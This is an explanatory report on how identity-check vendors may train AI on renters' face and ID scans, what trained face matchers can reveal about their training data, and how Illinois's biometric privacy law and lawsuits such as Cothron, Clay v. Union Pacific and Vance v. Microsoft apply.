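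A subprocessor that receives an image is technically able to train on it, so its contract matters. Under UK law, according to the ICO, a processor may use personal data only on the controller's written instructions. If it trains on the data for its own purposes, it becomes a controller, as Onfido probably did. A contract that permits training would be stronger evidence that a company trained on the images than its name on a list of subprocessors. An admission, or a model that reproduces details from the documents, would be stronger still.

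### Recordings of leasing calls

Software suppliers can also train models on their clients' data. Funnel Leasing offers property managers a feature called Speaker ID, which makes voiceprints from recorded leasing calls to identify who is speaking. Property managers use it to evaluate their leasing agents and see who needs training. Funnel states in its biometric policy that it also trains models on the recordings. It may use recordings from a single apartment complex or from all of a client company's locations, but it doesn't combine voice data from different client companies.

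Funnel's policy is strong evidence that the company trains on calls, but it is less clear whose voices it uses. The policy's example concerns leasing agents, but the other person on a call is normally a renter, and according to the policy Speaker ID extracts voiceprints from "individuals participating on calls". Some training recordings therefore probably include renters, though this is not confirmed. By contrast, Funnel rules out any commercial use of selfies beyond purposes such as identity checks, legal compliance and fraud prevention.

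### Outside developers and general-purpose models

There is less evidence that scans from identity checks reach unrelated AI developers. The dating site OkCupid passed users' photos to the AI company Clarifai, but people had uploaded them to find a partner, not to prove who they were. Shi and Jain's collection shows that real ID photos and matching selfies have reached university researchers. In describing the collection, they don't say who gathered it or what the cardholders had agreed to.

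The documents from Entrust, Onfido, Persona and Funnel do not describe giving renters' scans to developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, for training. This does not prove that it has never happened, because AI companies rarely publish their full training sets and vendors' policies cover only what the vendors do themselves. A scan could also end up in training data without any agreement between companies, since developers train partly on material from the open web and could collect a stolen license that someone had posted there. So far, this has not been documented for renters' scans.

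### Government test sets

Governments have used photographs from their own files to test face recognition. NIST's test images include visa photographs and police mugshots. A visa applicant who refuses to be photographed gives up the visa, and a person under arrest has even less choice.

Developers send NIST their software and NIST runs the tests, so developers don't receive the pictures and the software isn't trained on them. The pictures still influence commercial products, because developers try to improve their scores and clients can compare scores before they buy. Fatima and colleagues studied five identity-check products, three of which used face-matching algorithms that NIST had tested.

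That study also shows that a government agency can test such products with people's permission. The volunteers signed a consent form that an ethics board had approved, and the vendors had to delete all data within 24 hours of each check. The disadvantage is that 3,991 volunteers are far fewer people than a government photo archive contains.

### What a model retains after the images are gone

A trained face matcher is much smaller than the set of photos used to train it. One of Deng and colleagues' training sets had 5.8 million images, and their larger network was 250 megabytes, or about 43 bytes per image. A single color image of 112 by 112 pixels is about 37,600 bytes before compression. The network is too small to contain copies of all the photos, but it may retain some information about the people in them.

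One such trace is how close together a person's templates lie. During training, the loss function pulls each person's templates together, so they may end up closer to each other than the templates of someone who wasn't in the training set. An auditor with several photos of someone can run them through the matcher and calculate the average cosine similarity between the resulting templates. An unusually high average suggests that the person was in the training set.

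In *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition*, Öztürk and Marcel (2026) applied this measure and three related ones to 180 models. They varied the network, the loss function, the length of training and the number of people in the training set, from 1,000 to about 206,000. The number of people mattered most. The more people a model had trained on, the harder it was to distinguish them from people outside the training set.

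Öztürk and Marcel also found a flaw that can make such tests look better than they are. If the strangers' photos vary more in age, pose or quality, their templates spread out for that reason alone, and the people from the training set seem to stand out. One earlier test they review reached 99 percent accuracy, but on only four models.

Training on millions of people probably leaves a fainter trace of each one, although Öztürk and Marcel did not test collections of that size. A fainter trace protects privacy but makes it harder for a renter to prove that a vendor trained on their face. To prove it, the renter would also need the templates, but most people who take an identity check learn at most whether they passed.

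Models that generate pictures or text can retain more. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which image generators and language models reproduced training examples after repeated prompting. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) reports that three image generators had each memorized some of their training images. A face matcher returns only a template, so it can't be prompted for a picture. Entrust's document reader is a vision-language model, which produces text. A model of that type trained on real licenses might be able to reproduce a name or a license number. This is an inference from other models, not a known flaw in Entrust's.

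Deleting the photos but keeping the templates gives people little protection. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) considers an attacker who has a leaked template and can run other pictures through the software that made it. The attacker collects public photos or generates artificial faces, converts them into templates and trains a model to turn templates back into faces. From the leaked template, this model produces a picture of the victim, which the attacker can submit to the same face recognition system or a different one. According to *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025), the latest reconstructions are photo-realistic and reliably pass face comparison. A good liveness check might still stop the attacker.

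The network's last layer, which developers remove after training, poses a similar risk. Deng and colleagues measured an angle of 14.29 degrees between people's centers in that layer and the average of their templates, a cosine similarity of 0.97. A person's center is therefore close to being a template of their face. If a developer keeps a copy of the whole network, including the last layer, to resume training later, it could delete every photo and stored template and still have something like a template for each person in the training set. Reconstruction methods might also work on these centers, though the studies above start from ordinary templates.

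Vendors also build new models by fine-tuning old ones, so a deleted photo can still influence models that were never trained on it directly. The surest way to remove that influence is to retrain from a version that had not been trained on the photo. Regulators have sometimes required a company to delete the model itself, as they did with the photo app Everalbum.

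## What the Illinois biometric law requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), or BIPA, made Illinois the first US state to regulate how private companies handle biometric data. The time-clock lawsuits were brought under this law. It requires companies to get written consent and limits what they can do with the data afterwards. It does not stop a landlord or employer from turning away someone who refuses to sign.

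When the act passed, companies were testing finger scans in Illinois grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. Legislators were mainly concerned that a person cannot replace a stolen fingerprint, unlike a stolen Social Security number.

### What counts as biometric data

The act defines a "biometric identifier" as a fingerprint, a voiceprint, a retina or iris scan, or a scan of hand or face geometry. It also covers "biometric information", meaning information based on an identifier and used to identify someone, such as a template. It does not cover anything else, such as the pointer movements that Entrust may record.

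The act does not count photographs, signatures, demographic data or descriptions of height or eye color as biometric data. A company that stores only the selfie from an identity check therefore holds no biometric data under the act, although it could still make a template from the selfie.

Companies have argued that the act excludes face templates made from photographs, because it excludes photographs and information derived from them. The opposing argument is that the act lists scans of face geometry among the identifiers it covers, whether the software measures a live face or a picture of one. A federal judge in Chicago accepted this argument in *Rivera v. Google* (2017). The companies' reading would remove most of the act's protection for faces, since face matchers generally work from camera images.

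The distinction also affects AI training, because a face matcher computes face templates during training, while a forgery detector can be trained without measuring anyone's face.

The law also excludes information captured from a patient in a health care setting and information collected for treatment, payment or operations under the federal health privacy law. In *Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court applied the second exclusion to nurses who scanned their fingerprints to open medication cabinets. The ruling doesn't exempt every scan of hospital staff, so it doesn't settle a case like that of Latisha Skinner, who says her hospital made her enroll with ID.me.

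Retailers have also tried to use the health care exclusions. A federal appeals court revived a suit over an eyewear company's online try-on tool because the court needed more evidence on whether the exclusions applied, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool*.

### What a company must do

Before collecting a person's biometric data, a company must tell them in writing that it will do so, for what specific purpose and for how long, and get a written release. An employer that hands out the release form a month after installing a fingerprint clock has already broken the law, even if everyone signs.

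These duties apply to any private entity that collects, buys or "otherwise obtain[s]" the data. A verification vendor can therefore have its own duty to get a release, even when the landlord required the check. People have sued vendors on this basis.

A company that possesses biometric data must also publish a schedule for destroying it. The company must destroy the data once the initial purpose for collecting it is satisfied, and no later than three years after the person's last interaction with the company. The three-year limit is the one at issue in Skinner's suit. If a landlord needs a template only to let a renter tour a home one afternoon, the purpose ends that afternoon. But companies describe the purpose themselves, and "preventing fraud" can last much longer than "opening the door". The schedule doesn't have to cover photographs, and the act doesn't mention models trained on the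 data.

Companies may not "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" biometric data, even with the person's consent. The meaning of "otherwise profit" is less clear. Read literally, it would stop a vendor from charging for a face check, which seems unlikely to be the intent, since the act allows companies to run such checks with a release. If using people's templates to improve a product counts as profiting from the data, the exception for product improvement in Entrust's policy would be unlawful even with users' consent.

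The rule on disclosure is looser, allowing a company to pass on biometric data if the person consents, if the disclosure completes a financial transaction the person requested, or if a law, warrant or subpoena requires it. A vendor that stores templates with a cloud company will usually need the person's consent, which helps explain why consent screens mention the vendor's providers. A landlord can't voluntarily give the police a tenant's template without the tenant's consent, though the act doesn't stop the landlord from handing over the tenant's photograph.

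Finally, a company must protect biometric data with the care that is reasonable in its industry, and at least as well as it protects other sensitive information, such as Social Security numbers. The first requirement is weak if the whole industry is careless. Neither requirement applies to license photographs alone, so victims of the IDScan.net theft would have trouble using this part of the act unless the thieves also took templates.

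Most of these duties apply only if a company has the data. In 2026 the same appeals court rejected a suit by Samsung phone and tablet users because they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung possessed their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. A vendor that keeps templates on its own servers could hardly use that defense.

### A signature without a free choice

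The act defines a written release as informed written consent, an electronic signature or, in employment, "a release executed by an employee as a condition of employment". An employer can therefore tell a worker to sign or lose the job, and the signature still counts as a release. A worker who refuses might have a claim under another law, for example if the objection is religious, but the act doesn't require the employer to offer a PIN or a card instead.

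The act has no similar phrase about renters or customers, so a renter could argue that the legislature allowed compulsory releases only at work and that consent elsewhere has to be freer. But the act requires consent to be "informed", which concerns what the person knows, and no section prohibits a landlord from requiring a scan for a tour. Colorado's law, by contrast, limits when an employer may require such consent.

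In 2024 the legislature added electronic signatures to BIPA's definition of a written release. An electronic signature can be any electronic symbol or process that a person adopts with the intent to sign, so clicking "Accept" can be enough. A company can comply with BIPA by showing people a short, accurate notice and a button before it collects their data. The notice gives people information they might not otherwise get, including how long the company will keep their data, but it doesn't help someone who objects and still needs the home.

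### Who is exempt

BIPA doesn't apply to state or local government agencies, or to their contractors while they work for those agencies. A vendor that screens benefit claims for an Illinois agency is exempt for that work, but not when it checks a private hospital's staff. The exemption doesn't mention contractors of federal agencies.

The railroad Union Pacific invoked the contractor exemption to fight claims by truck drivers who say it scanned their fingerprints without the required consent. Bilyk (2026) reported in October, in *State contractor exemption doesn’t shield UP from truckers’ IL fingerprint scan suit*, that the defense failed and that potentially thousands of drivers can proceed with a class action.

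The exemption for financial institutions is broader. It covers any financial institution or affiliate subject to the privacy rules of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 federal law. It exempts the whole institution, not just its financial work, so a bank is exempt even when it fingerprints its own cleaners.

Courts have also applied the exemption for financial institutions to universities. In 2022 federal judges dismissed suits against DePaul and Bradley over face scans during online exams, because of the universities' role in student lending.

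Some verification vendors may try the same argument. If Plaid qualified, for example, the renters it checks could not sue it under BIPA, even though they were not using a financial service. A vendor that only works for banks has a weaker argument, because an affiliate is usually a company under common ownership with the bank.

### Who can sue, and for how long

BIPA lets "any person aggrieved" by a violation sue, and it doesn't assign enforcement to any government agency. The winner may recover $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if these are higher. The court can also award legal fees and order the company to change its practices.

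Companies at first argued that a person without a loss was not "aggrieved". Six Flags, an amusement park operator, made this argument when Stacy Rosenbach sued it for scanning her 14-year-old son's fingerprints for a season pass. In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled for her in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, holding that a person can sue over a violation of their rights under the act without showing any further harm. Without this ruling, hardly anyone could sue under the act, because people whose templates a company stores can rarely show a loss.

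The number of BIPA cases filed in federal court rose from 12 in 2018 to 173 in 2020, according to *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025).

The act sets no deadline for suing. In *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers*, decided in February 2023, an employer argued for the one-year limit that Illinois applies to some privacy claims involving publication. The Illinois Supreme Court instead applied the state's default five-year limit to every claim under BIPA. The longer limit especially helps workers, who may not want to sue an employer until they have left.

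### Whether each scan counts

Later that month, the same court decided when the five years begin. Latrina Cothron, who managed a White Castle restaurant, had to scan her fingerprint to see her pay stubs and use a computer. The company argued that her claim arose at the first scan, years earlier, so she had sued too late. The court held in *Cothron v. White Castle* that a new claim arises with every scan or transmission, which made her suit timely.

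If the ruling also meant that damages were due for every scan, White Castle might owe about $17 billion to some 9,500 current and former employees, or about $1.8 million each. Under the act, a winner "may" recover damages, which the court interpreted as allowing judges to award less. It found no sign that the legislature wanted to destroy businesses, and asked legislators to clarify how to calculate damages.

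In the only BIPA jury verdict that Fensom and colleagues describe, a federal jury found in October 2022 that the railroad BNSF had violated the act 45,600 times. The jury counted one violation for each driver who had to register fingerprints at BNSF's railyards, not one for each scan. At $5,000 per violation, the award came to $228 million. The judge later threw out the award and ordered a new trial on damages, and BNSF settled for $75 million, or about $1,645 per driver before legal fees.

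The legislature changed the rule on August 2, 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, and the person can recover at most once for it. The same applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient.

### What one worker could recover

Suppose a worker who never signed a release scans a finger at the start and end of each shift, 250 days a year for two years. That makes 2 × 250 × 2 = 1,000 scans. The table shows the most the worker could claim for unlawful collection if every scan counted as a separate violation, and the most under the amendment.

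| Case | If every scan counts | Under the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, negligent violation | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| One worker, reckless or intentional violation | $5,000,000 | $5,000 |
| 200 such workers, negligent violation | $200,000,000 | $200,000 |

Courts were never likely to award the damages in the first column, because judges could reduce them. They mattered in settlement talks, where a company had to consider even a small chance of losing $200 million.

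Under the amendment, a person can sometimes recover more than $1,000. If the employer had also sent each scan to the clock's manufacturer without consent, the worker could claim another $1,000 for those disclosures, and another $1,000 if the scans went to a second recipient. Switching from fingerprints to face scans could also add a claim, because the employer would have collected two identifiers. The total would still be a few thousand dollars.

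The amendment also weakens the incentive to correct a violation. Under the old reading, every additional day of scanning could add $2,000 in damages per worker. Now, after an employer's first unlawful scan of a worker's finger, further scans of that finger add nothing. If the employer hires 30 people a year, waiting another year to introduce a consent form adds at most $30,000 in damages for negligent collection, and nothing if nobody sues.

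### Whether the amendment applies to older cases

The legislature did not specify whether the amendment covered cases already in court. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, says Union Pacific scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times as he entered and left its facilities. At $5,000 a scan, he could have claimed $7.5 million, but under the amendment he could claim only $5,000.

Federal trial judges disagreed about whether the amendment applied to older cases. Judge Elaine Bucklo applied it to one in November 2024, then reversed her decision four months later. Judge Georgia Alexakis refused to apply it to Clay's case, but in June 2025 she allowed Union Pacific to seek an early appeal, according to *Illinois Federal Court Certifies Interlocutory Appeal To Seventh Circuit On The Retroactivity* (Maatman, Schaller and Garippo, 2025).

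On April 1, 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, ruled for the companies in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*. Chief Judge Brennan (2026) began with the state's rule that, when an amendment doesn't specify when it applies, changes to people's rights and duties apply only to the future, while procedural changes also apply to pending cases. Illinois courts generally treat a change to the available damages as procedural.

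Brennan placed the amendment in the second group for two reasons. The legislature changed the section on damages but not the section on companies' duties. It also wrote that a person can get "at most, one recovery", which limits the award but not the right to sue.

The workers replied that the amendment also turns many scans into "a single violation". In their view, *Cothron* had already made each scan a violation, so the amendment erased violations that had taken place. Brennan answered that *Cothron* had decided only when claims arise, and had not interpreted the word "violation" in the section on damages. This is the more vulnerable part of the opinion, because Brennan concedes that the Illinois Supreme Court sometimes used "claim" and "violation" interchangeably in *Cothron*, and a state judge could read that as support for the workers.

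The workers also argued that the change removed companies' financial incentive to stop violating the act. Brennan accepted that penalties influence behavior, but pointed out that every change to damages affects behavior and Illinois courts still treat such changes as procedural.

Under Brennan's reading, *Cothron*'s rule on timing still applies. A worker whose employer first scanned her in 2016 and last scanned her in 2025 could still sue in 2026, though she could recover only once for the repeated collection. Fensom and colleagues, writing before *Clay*, described the amendment as effectively overturning *Cothron*'s holding on damages, but according to Brennan, *Cothron* contained no such holding.

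### The state courts after Clay

*Clay* binds federal trial judges in Illinois, but it is only a prediction of what the Illinois Supreme Court would decide. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* (2026) reports that several state courts had already ruled that the amendment does not apply to older cases. The firm, which defends companies, acknowledges that the state's highest court could make the final decision. Vedder's *BIPA Bellwether Seventh Circuit Finds Damages Limitation Retroactive* (2026) makes the same point, though Vedder considers the federal court's reasoning well supported.

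*Clay* could also move more cases into state court. A federal court can usually hear an individual's state-law claim against a company from another state only if more than $75,000 is at stake. The plaintiff's damages fell below that threshold when Judge Bucklo first applied the amendment, according to Paul Hastings' *7th Circuit Confirms BIPA Amendment Has Retroactive Application* (2026). If every scan counted at $1,000, a worker who clocked in and out once a day would pass $75,000 in 38 days. With only one recovery per person, almost no individual can reach that amount, so these workers would have to sue in state court, where judges don't have to follow *Clay*.

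Even so, experts expect the ruling to lower settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026). Companies with many workers still face large claims because the limit applies to each person. According to Law360's *Universal Trucker Gets Class OK In Ill. Biometric Privacy Row*, a federal judge recently let a former employee of Universal Intermodal, one of the companies in the *Clay* appeals, represent other workers as a class, even though some might have signed consent forms.

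### Who sued, and over what

The study by Fensom and colleagues at the economic consulting firm Analysis Group is the most complete account of these lawsuits. They reviewed 909 BIPA cases filed in federal court between January 1, 2015 and September 1, 2024. For each, they recorded the type of biometric data, the industry and whether the plaintiff was a worker or a consumer.

Workers brought 58 percent of the cases and consumers 42 percent. The two groups sued over different technologies:

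| Type of scan | Share of all cases | Most common among |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | 52% | Workers (83% of their cases) |
| Face geometry | 40% | Consumers (84% of their cases) |
| Hand geometry | 11% | Workers (16% of their cases) |
| Voiceprint | 7% | Consumers (13% of their cases) |
| Iris | 1% | Not given |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some cases involved several types of scan. Between 2020 and 2022, face and voice cases became more common while fingerprint cases declined. Fensom and colleagues link this shift to the move to contactless technology and remote work during the pandemic. Lawsuits over software that monitors students during online exams rose from one in 2020 to eight in 2021.

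Manufacturing and retail accounted for 44 percent of cases. Together with the information industry and transportation and warehousing, they accounted for about two-thirds. The manufacturing figure somewhat overstates how often people sued over scans at ordinary factories, because 100 of its 240 cases involved makers of computer equipment, and most of those were suits against companies that supply biometric technology. The other 140, about 15 percent of all cases, are a better guide.

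Fensom and colleagues suggest that workers may sue more often because they have fewer ways to opt out, while consumers can often choose whether to turn on a face or fingerprint feature. That is plausible, but the number of cases can't confirm it, because class actions are also easier to organize when time clocks scan large groups of people in the same way and the employer has a list of their names.

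The study leaves out cases that stayed in state court, because no systematic records of them exist. Plaintiffs typically file BIPA class actions in state court, and companies then try to move them to federal court, so the 909 cases are only part of the total and may not be typical of the rest. Nor can a count of lawsuits measure how many companies broke the law without being sued, and a renter who never learns which vendor scanned her face is unlikely to sue.

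## Illinois suits over identity checks and AI training

Many BIPA suits over identity checks are against the verification vendor. Most of these suits concern notice and consent at the time of the scan. The main rulings on AI training come from other cases, in which companies obtained photos that people had posted online.

### Two suits over rental checks

When Nicholas Heger was looking for an apartment in Chicago, one application required him to record his driver's license and then scan his face so that software could compare the two. He sued CheckpointID and IDScan.net in state court in early 2023, according to Biometric Update's *CheckpointID and IDScan move BIPA case to US federal court*. He alleges that the service didn't get his express consent to collect his facial features or tell him how it would manage the data. CheckpointID, a unit of MRI Software, began working with IDScan.net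 in 2019 to sell these checks to leasing agents, property managers and security guards, according to Biometric Update's *IDScan.net licenses facial biometrics and ID validation technology for apartment buildings*.

The companies moved the case to federal court in April 2023 under a law that lets federal courts hear class actions with at least 100 members and more than $5 million at stake. At $1,000 per person, just over 5,000 renters would meet the dollar threshold. That amount is what the plaintiffs could ask for, so the companies could cite it without conceding that they owe anything. Law360's *Heger v. CheckpointID, Inc., et al* (2023) lists Martha Pacold as the judge. No settlement or ruling on Heger's allegations is publicly known.

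The second suit concerns Sonder, which rented out furnished apartments for short stays. David Freifeld, who lives in Illinois, booked four nights at a Sonder property in Florida through Expedia in May 2024. Sonder then asked for a picture of his driver's license. In *Freifeld v. Sonder Holdings Inc* (Edelman, Clark and Coughlin, 2024), his lawyers allege that Persona made a template from the license photo and compared it with him when he checked in. They say he never consented and nobody told him how long the companies would keep the data. Their only claim is under section 15(b) of BIPA, which requires notice and a written release. They do not accuse Persona of training AI on his data.

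Freifeld wanted to represent Sonder customers who had Illinois addresses or had stayed at one of its eight Chicago properties. Those who stayed in Chicago have the stronger claim, because BIPA doesn't apply to events outside Illinois. Freifeld may have sent the license picture from home, but he checked in at a Florida beach property. No ruling in his case is publicly known either. Sonder went into liquidation in November 2025, so any payment is more likely to come from Persona.

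### What Incode, Onfido and Jumio settled

In November 2023, Mathieu Aspel signed up for Chime, a financial app with more than 12 million US users, and uploaded his license and a selfie, which a vendor called Incode compared. In *Aspel v. Incode Technologies, Inc* (2023), his lawyers allege that the check looked like Chime's own, that neither company told him Incode was involved, and that Chime's privacy notice did not disclose Incode's role or link to Incode's policy.

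The complaint compares this with the case of Pay By Touch, a company that supplied fingerprint scanners to Illinois stores and filed for bankruptcy in 2007. Most shoppers did not know that the scanners sent their prints to Pay By Touch rather than to the store, and the bankruptcy meant that millions of prints might be sold. Legislators passed BIPA the next year, partly in response. If Aspel's account is right, his situation was similar, because he could not ask a company he had never heard of to delete his data.

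Incode agreed to pay $4 million, according to ID Tech's *Incode Agrees to $4M Settlement in Illinois Biometric Privacy Lawsuit* (2025). The settlement covers people in Illinois who uploaded a selfie and an ID to any service that used Incode, not only Chime, between November 11, 2018 and August 5, 2024. They did not need to prove that they had used such a service, which is sensible because they may not have known Incode was involved. The estimated payment was $65 to $240 per person. Before legal fees, $4 million would pay about 17,000 people at the higher figure or 62,000 at the lower one. ID Tech mentions no promise to change the consent screens or delete any data.

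Freddy Sosa, a customer of an online marketplace that used Onfido's identity check, sued Onfido. Biometric Update's *Biometric privacy suit alleges Onfido violated Illinois' informed consent rules* reports his allegations that he had given no written permission and that Onfido had not told him how long it would keep his biometric data. He also alleged that Onfido compared images with a store of "known faces", which would be a one-to-many search. These allegations concern the identity check, not AI training, although Onfido was training face matchers on images from its clients' checks around the time he sued, as it told the UK regulator. Onfido later settled the case.

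Jumio settled a BIPA suit in 2020 and said then that it was helping its clients comply with the act. The settlement led to the 2022 dismissal of a suit against one of those clients, the office-space company WeWork, according to Biometric Update's *Jumio named in BIPA lawsuit over crypto ID verification*. People kept suing Jumio after the settlement. Cory Davis alleged that the company had not changed its practices and had collected his biometric data without informed consent, according to Biometric Update's *Binance biometrics deployment draws pile-on data privacy allegation against Jumio*.

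Two more suits against Jumio followed in March 2024. In one, a user of the cryptocurrency app Phemex alleged that Jumio had kept his face template after verifying him and had no written deletion schedule. The other concerns Instacart shoppers, who had to upload a photo of themselves and their license before they could deliver groceries, according to ClassAction.org's *Jumio Facing Class Action Over Alleged Collection of Instacart Shoppers' Facial Scans*. The allegations do not prove that Jumio ignored the settlement, but they suggest that paying one group of users did little to protect it from suits by others.

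The company that hires an identity-check vendor sometimes pays to settle a suit. Walmart chose Persona in 2023 to check the faces of drivers on its Spark delivery app and later settled a driver's BIPA claims, according to Biometric Update's *Illinois biometric data privacy lawsuit merry-go-round keeps spinning*.

### What a settlement proves

A settlement shows that a company preferred to pay a fixed sum rather than continue in court. The judge who approves a class settlement decides whether it is fair to the class, not whether the company broke the law.

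Fixed damages give even a company with a good defense reason to settle. If 50,000 people in Illinois used a vendor's identity check, damages of $1,000 each could total $50 million. A vendor that put its chance of losing at 10 percent would still have an expected loss of $5 million plus legal fees, so it would make sense to settle for $4 million. The size of the Incode settlement is therefore weak evidence of whether Incode violated BIPA.

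Like other settlements, the Incode settlement leaves legal questions open for later cases, including whether a vendor can rely on consent that its client collected and what information about training a consent screen must include. Paying class members also doesn't remove the influence of their data from a model. That would require a separate settlement term, and a class whose complaint concerns only the missing release has little reason to bargain for one.

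### Whose arbitration clause applies

Many apps' terms require users to arbitrate disputes. The vendors behind those apps would like to use the same clause, but they often have no contract with the user. Aspel's lawyers argued in advance that his agreement to arbitrate was with Chime and did not extend to Chime's vendors.

In *Sosa v. Onfido* (2021), the federal appeals court for Illinois refused to let Onfido enforce the marketplace's arbitration clause against Sosa, and it rejected a similar attempt by Mitek a year later. Courts elsewhere may disagree. In September 2025, a federal judge in California let the data analytics company Amplitude enforce DoorDash's arbitration agreement even though Amplitude was not a party to it, according to Bloomberg Law's *DoorDash Consumers Must Arbitrate Amplitude Data Privacy Claims* (2025). That case did not involve biometric data or Illinois law, but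 a vendor could still cite it.

A hidden vendor that never shows users its terms has neither a release that satisfies BIPA nor a clause that limits lawsuits. A vendor with its own consent screen can get both with one click. Persona's policy, for example, includes a class-action waiver.

Users of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase sued after their arbitration was closed, Biometric Update reports. They say that they paid their arbitration fees but Coinbase refused to pay its own.

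### Training as collection without consent

The most important training cases concern *Diversity in Faces*, a dataset that IBM built from Flickr photos. Flickr's former parent company had compiled about 99 million images as a reference library for training AI, according to Perkins Coie's *New Biometrics Lawsuits Signal Potential Legal Risks in AI* (2020). IBM selected about a million of them, measured the faces and offered the results to other companies and researchers. IBM wanted to reduce bias. Many face recognition systems before 2018 worked poorly on people who were not male and light-skinned, according to the court in *Vance v. Microsoft* (2022).

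Tim Janecyk, a photographer, and Steven Vance had uploaded photos to Flickr from Illinois. They sued IBM in separate cases in January 2020 and later sued several companies that had obtained the dataset, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Neither man had given his photos to these companies. They alleged that the companies had obtained scans of their faces without a written release, in breach of section 15(b).

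Microsoft replied that section 15(b) applies only to companies that actively collect data from the person. The judge rejected this in March 2021, according to Midpage's *Vance v. Microsoft Corporation*. The section also covers companies that "otherwise obtain" biometric data, and Microsoft had applied for and downloaded the dataset. The judge also held that a scan made from a photograph counts as biometric data.

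Under this reading, if someone scans their face to rent an apartment and the vendor passes the resulting template to an AI developer, the developer could need that person's written release, even if the two had never dealt with each other. If the developer received only selfies, section 15(b) would not apply until it measured the faces in them.

In ruling on the motion to dismiss, the judge had to assume that Microsoft had used the dataset as alleged. Later evidence indicated that employees of Microsoft and Amazon had not used IBM's facial measurements, and that the companies had not used the dataset to train or improve their face recognition, according to Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies*.

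Plaintiffs also struggle to show that a company used their own data. Tyrone Brantley sued Prisma Labs, whose Lensa app turns selfies into drawings, alleging that the company trained on his biometric data from the web dataset LAION-5B. He acknowledged that he had never uploaded his images to it. A federal judge in Illinois dismissed the case in August 2024 because Brantley lacked standing and the court lacked jurisdiction over Prisma, according to Inside Class Actions' *Judge Makes Class Action Claims Against Magic Avatar AI App Disappear* (2024). Someone who took an identity check can at least show that the vendor had an image of their face, but they would still need evidence of what the vendor did with it.

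A newer suit focuses mainly on AI training. Loevy & Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026) accuses ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, of training on people's voices without consent. The plaintiffs' lawyers cite the company's privacy notice, which describes analyzing speech to form "a distinct voice model" of the speaker. They treat this as an admission, but a notice about how the product handles a customer's recording may not describe how the company trained its underlying models.

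### The defense that it happened outside Illinois

Microsoft and Amazon won their cases mainly on geography. Illinois laws normally apply only to events that took place "primarily and substantially" in the state. Judges consider where the plaintiff lives and was harmed. In internet cases, they also consider where people accessed the data and where the company operates.

Vance and Janecyk lived in Illinois and had uploaded their photos there. But IBM, not Microsoft, had scanned the faces, and Microsoft had obtained the dataset outside Illinois. The plaintiffs argued that Microsoft might have stored a copy on an Illinois server. In October 2022 the judge found this irrelevant because section 15(b) regulates acquiring biometric data, not storing it in encrypted form afterwards. This account comes from *Amazon and Microsoft Win Summary Judgment* by Perkins Coie, the law firm that represented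 Google in the parallel case.

Google also won at first, when a federal court in California dismissed the BIPA claims in March 2024. The complaint contained too few facts linking Google's conduct to Illinois, according to Biometric Update's *Google's BIPA extraterritoriality dismissal provides key lessons*. Inside Privacy describes this as a summary judgment ruling, which would have involved reviewing the evidence, but the court had ruled only on the complaint, which left room for the case to continue. In December 2024 Judge Beth Labson Freeman found it could be inferred that the events occurred mainly in Illinois, and she let the section 15(b) claim proceed. No later ruling in the case is publicly known.

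It is usually much easier to show that an identity check happened in Illinois. Someone who scans their face with a phone in a Chicago apartment has given up the data in Illinois, wherever the vendor's servers are. The vendor could still argue that it trained its models in another state, so the person would do better to base the claim on the scan and argue that a notice describing only an identity check did not disclose the "specific purpose" of training. The claim would tend to be weaker against a developer that later got the templates from the vendor, because that developer's position would be more like Microsoft's.

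### Whether training is a way to profit

Vance and Janecyk also sued under section 15(c), which forbids companies to "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" biometric data. They argued that a company profits from face scans if it uses them to improve a product it sells. Microsoft answered that the section concerns exchanges of the data.

The judge largely agreed with Microsoft, reading "otherwise profit" as another transaction like selling, leasing or trading, in which a company gives someone else access to the data and receives something of value in return. The gain doesn't have to be money, since people also trade for other things. Law Street Media's *Court Dismisses Some of Remaining Claims in Microsoft Facial Recognition Suit* quotes the conclusion that section 15(c) forbids "commercial dissemination of biometric data for some sort of gain". An allegation that Microsoft had used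 the data to improve its own products did not meet that test.

Freeman rejected the section 15(c) claim against Google as well, according to Biometric Update's *US courts training plaintiffs and defendants on repurposing biometric data*. The section 15(b) claim survived because a company can break that section's consent rule the moment it obtains the data, whether or not it earns anything from them. Freeman also let the plaintiffs seek an injunction, but not money, for unjust enrichment.

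The rulings favor vendors that train on their own clients' scans. If other courts follow them, Entrust's exception for product improvement is probably compatible with section 15(c), as long as Entrust doesn't hand over the biometric data in the process. A weakness of the rulings is that they don't stop a company from profiting from a model trained on a million faces, which can earn it more than selling the templates once. A broader reading, however, could outlaw paid face checks altogether. Both rulings came from federal trial courts outside Illinois, so Illinois judges don't have to follow them.

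The line may also be hard to draw for some models. If a vendor sold a face matcher with its last training layer still attached, a plaintiff could argue that the vendor had also sold the near-templates stored there. A different complaint about the same dataset could also get further, since Biometric Update's *Amazon told to stay put in court, Microsoft might escape BIPA case* reports that Amazon's motion to dismiss failed while Microsoft's argument was succeeding.

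Users suing Photobucket, a photo storage site, allege that it changed its privacy policy so it could sell images from dormant accounts as AI training data, and that it treated people who ignored its email for 45 days as having agreed. Such a sale is the kind of exchange the judge in the Microsoft case described, although Photobucket could answer that it sold photographs, which BIPA doesn't count as biometric data.

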